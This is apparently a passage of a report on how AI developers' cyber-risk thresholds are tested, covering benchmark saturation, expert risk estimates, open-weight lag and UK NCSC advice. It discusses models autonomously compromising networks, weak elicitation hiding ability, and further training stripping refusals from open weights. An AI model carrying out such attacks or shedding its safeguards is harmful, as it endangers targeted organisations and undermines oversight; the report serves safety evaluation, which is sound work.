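| Anthropic | significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
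| Google DeepMind | help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Amazon | help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Microsoft (High) | give a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| Meta (Cyber 1) | automatically compromise a company-sized network protected by best practice |
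| OpenAI (High) | remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them |

None of the thresholds includes a benchmark score, but benchmarks can test some of them more directly than others. Meta's threshold describes something a model does by itself, which a cyber range can simulate. Amazon's and Microsoft's describe how much a model helps a person. A model that fails a test alone might still help someone who can correct its mistakes, so failing an ordinary benchmark is weaker evidence that a model is below these two thresholds than below Meta's, and a randomised trial like RAND's is a better test of them.

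Anthropic's rule covers both helping and automating, so showing that a model falls outside it requires evidence on both. Google DeepMind's rule is the hardest to connect to a test because expected harm also depends on the number of attackers and what they would have done without the model. The choice of test also matters. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard challenges in one version of Google DeepMind's benchmark and none in the next, so only the newer version could provide reassurance.

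The Forum, an industry body, says developers should base threshold decisions on several evaluations together, since a single result is unlikely to be decisive. It also says that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough, and that there is little agreement on best practice in protecting a target. Two members could therefore reach different decisions from identical results without breaking their own rules.

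Combining evaluations doesn't help if they all saturate together, because a developer gets little more reassurance from a model that passes three saturated tests than from a model that passes one. The Forum lists nine benchmarks that its members had cited, including Cybench, CyberGym and CVE-Bench. By September 2026, evaluators had called those three saturated.

### Turning scores into estimates of risk

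Google DeepMind's threshold implies converting test results into expected harm, and the Forum lists how to translate performance into risk as an open question. One way to attempt this is to ask experts how much more often attackers would succeed if they used a model with a given score.

Suppose a panel of experts judges that criminals succeed in 2% of attempts without AI, 4% with a model that solves half of Cybench, and 8% with a model that solves all of it. With 10,000 attempts a year and an average loss of $50,000 per success, the expected losses are:

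| Model available to attackers | Successful attacks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $10 million |
| Solves 50% of Cybench | 400 | $20 million |
| Solves 100% of Cybench | 800 | $40 million |

Every step in this calculation is uncertain, but a better model gets a higher estimate until scores reach 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both have perfect corrected scores, so both would get an estimate of $40 million, even though Mythos Preview solved about ten times as many ExploitGym tasks. If the experts had pictured something like Opus 4.6 when they chose 8%, $40 million would be only a minimum for Mythos Preview and every later model.

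Switching to a harder benchmark means asking the experts again, because their judgements were about Cybench. An analyst could instead convert scores on the new test into Cybench scores, but models near the top of Cybench would then get almost the same risk estimate even if their scores on the new test were far apart.

Contamination causes the opposite error. A model that had memorised Cybench solutions would get a high risk estimate without being any more useful to a criminal.

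### Where older tests still help

Many developers release models well behind the leaders, and an older test can still provide reassurance about those models. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, used all 40 Cybench tasks in deciding that Amazon's model was below the company's threshold. Nova 2.0 Lite scored up to 7.5% higher than Nova 1.0 Pro, which would be three more tasks if the figure means percentage points. Most of the gain came from easy challenges, and the model often needed step-by-step guidance.

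The same model scored above 85% on two tests of security knowledge, so those results were little reassurance. Its Cybench results were more reassuring because it still failed the harder tasks, many of which are easier than what Amazon's threshold describes. Possible contamination matters less here than for a leading model. If Nova had seen some of the solutions, its true ability would be lower than its score, which would strengthen the case for release.

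Poor elicitation would be more serious, since it could hide ability. Krishna and colleagues partly addressed this with expert tests on Hack The Box, a platform for practising attacks. They let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had people work with it. The last stage fits Amazon's threshold, which concerns the help a model gives a person. They found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security, and concluded that the model didn't give moderately skilled attackers the help the threshold describes. They name outside reviewers for biological and other weapons and for AI research, but none for hacking.

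Nova often identified a weakness but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. Krishna and colleagues suggest that its abilities "naturally align" with education and defence. That interpretation is doubtful, because the results reflect a lack of skill at exploitation and don't show that a more skilled version would still be better suited to defence.

Reassurance about a model's hacking ability is particularly valuable before a developer releases the model's weights. Before releasing its open-weight model Beam, the company Reflection evaluated the model's offensive abilities and also had Irregular test it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training can undo safety training, and anyone who downloads the weights can do that, so whoever decides whether to release them needs to know what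 the model could do without its refusals. An old CTF set would help them judge this if the model failed much of it, but would be of little use if the model solved nearly everything.

Older tests also help measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Evaluators find the closed model that had the same score as an open-weight model and count the months between the two releases. This works only if both models score in the middle of the test's range. Suppose the best closed models of January, May and September score as follows, and an open-weight model comes out in September.

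| | January | May | September | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated test | 60% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Harder test | 5% | 20% | 60% | 5% |

On the saturated test, the open-weight model matches the closed model from May and nearly ties with the one from September, so it seems to be at most four months behind. On the harder test, it matches the closed model from January, so it is eight months behind. A government relying on the saturated test would underestimate the lag and expect dangerous abilities to become freely available sooner than they would.

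### How governments use the results

Governments can use test results to advise people who might be attacked, though they usually don't decide whether a company may release a model. Help Net Security reports that after the Astra models solved Zero Energy, Peter Haigh of the UK's NCSC told organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier because it was probably out of date. He also advised them to install security updates within hours instead of days, reduce their exposure to the internet and monitor continuously for intruders.

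Haigh said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. That conclusion goes beyond what the range tested and draws on what the NCSC knows about how well companies usually protect themselves. He didn't claim the result proved that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The advice to review old analyses needs less evidence than a claim that a model has reached a threshold. Suppose a review and the resulting changes cost a company £20,000, and a serious breach would cost £2 million. The work is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than one percentage point. The company can decide that a reduction of that size is likely enough without knowing whether models can defeat a good security team.

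Another, more general reason to distrust an analysis from 2025 is that a failed test provides reassurance only about the model that failed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, for instance, gave no reassurance about GPT-6 Astra. If the analysis assumed that models couldn't carry out a complete attack, it may have been right only about the models of that year.

Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's to be available during 2027. His forecast relies on AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the leaders by four to six months. Astra was released in September 2026, so comparable open-weight models would arrive between January and March 2027. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for hacking, six to seven months, which would mean March or April. Organisations would have only months to prepare in either case, so the difference doesn't change the advice. Once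 such a model is available to download, OpenAI's access limits on Astra will not protect organisations from it.
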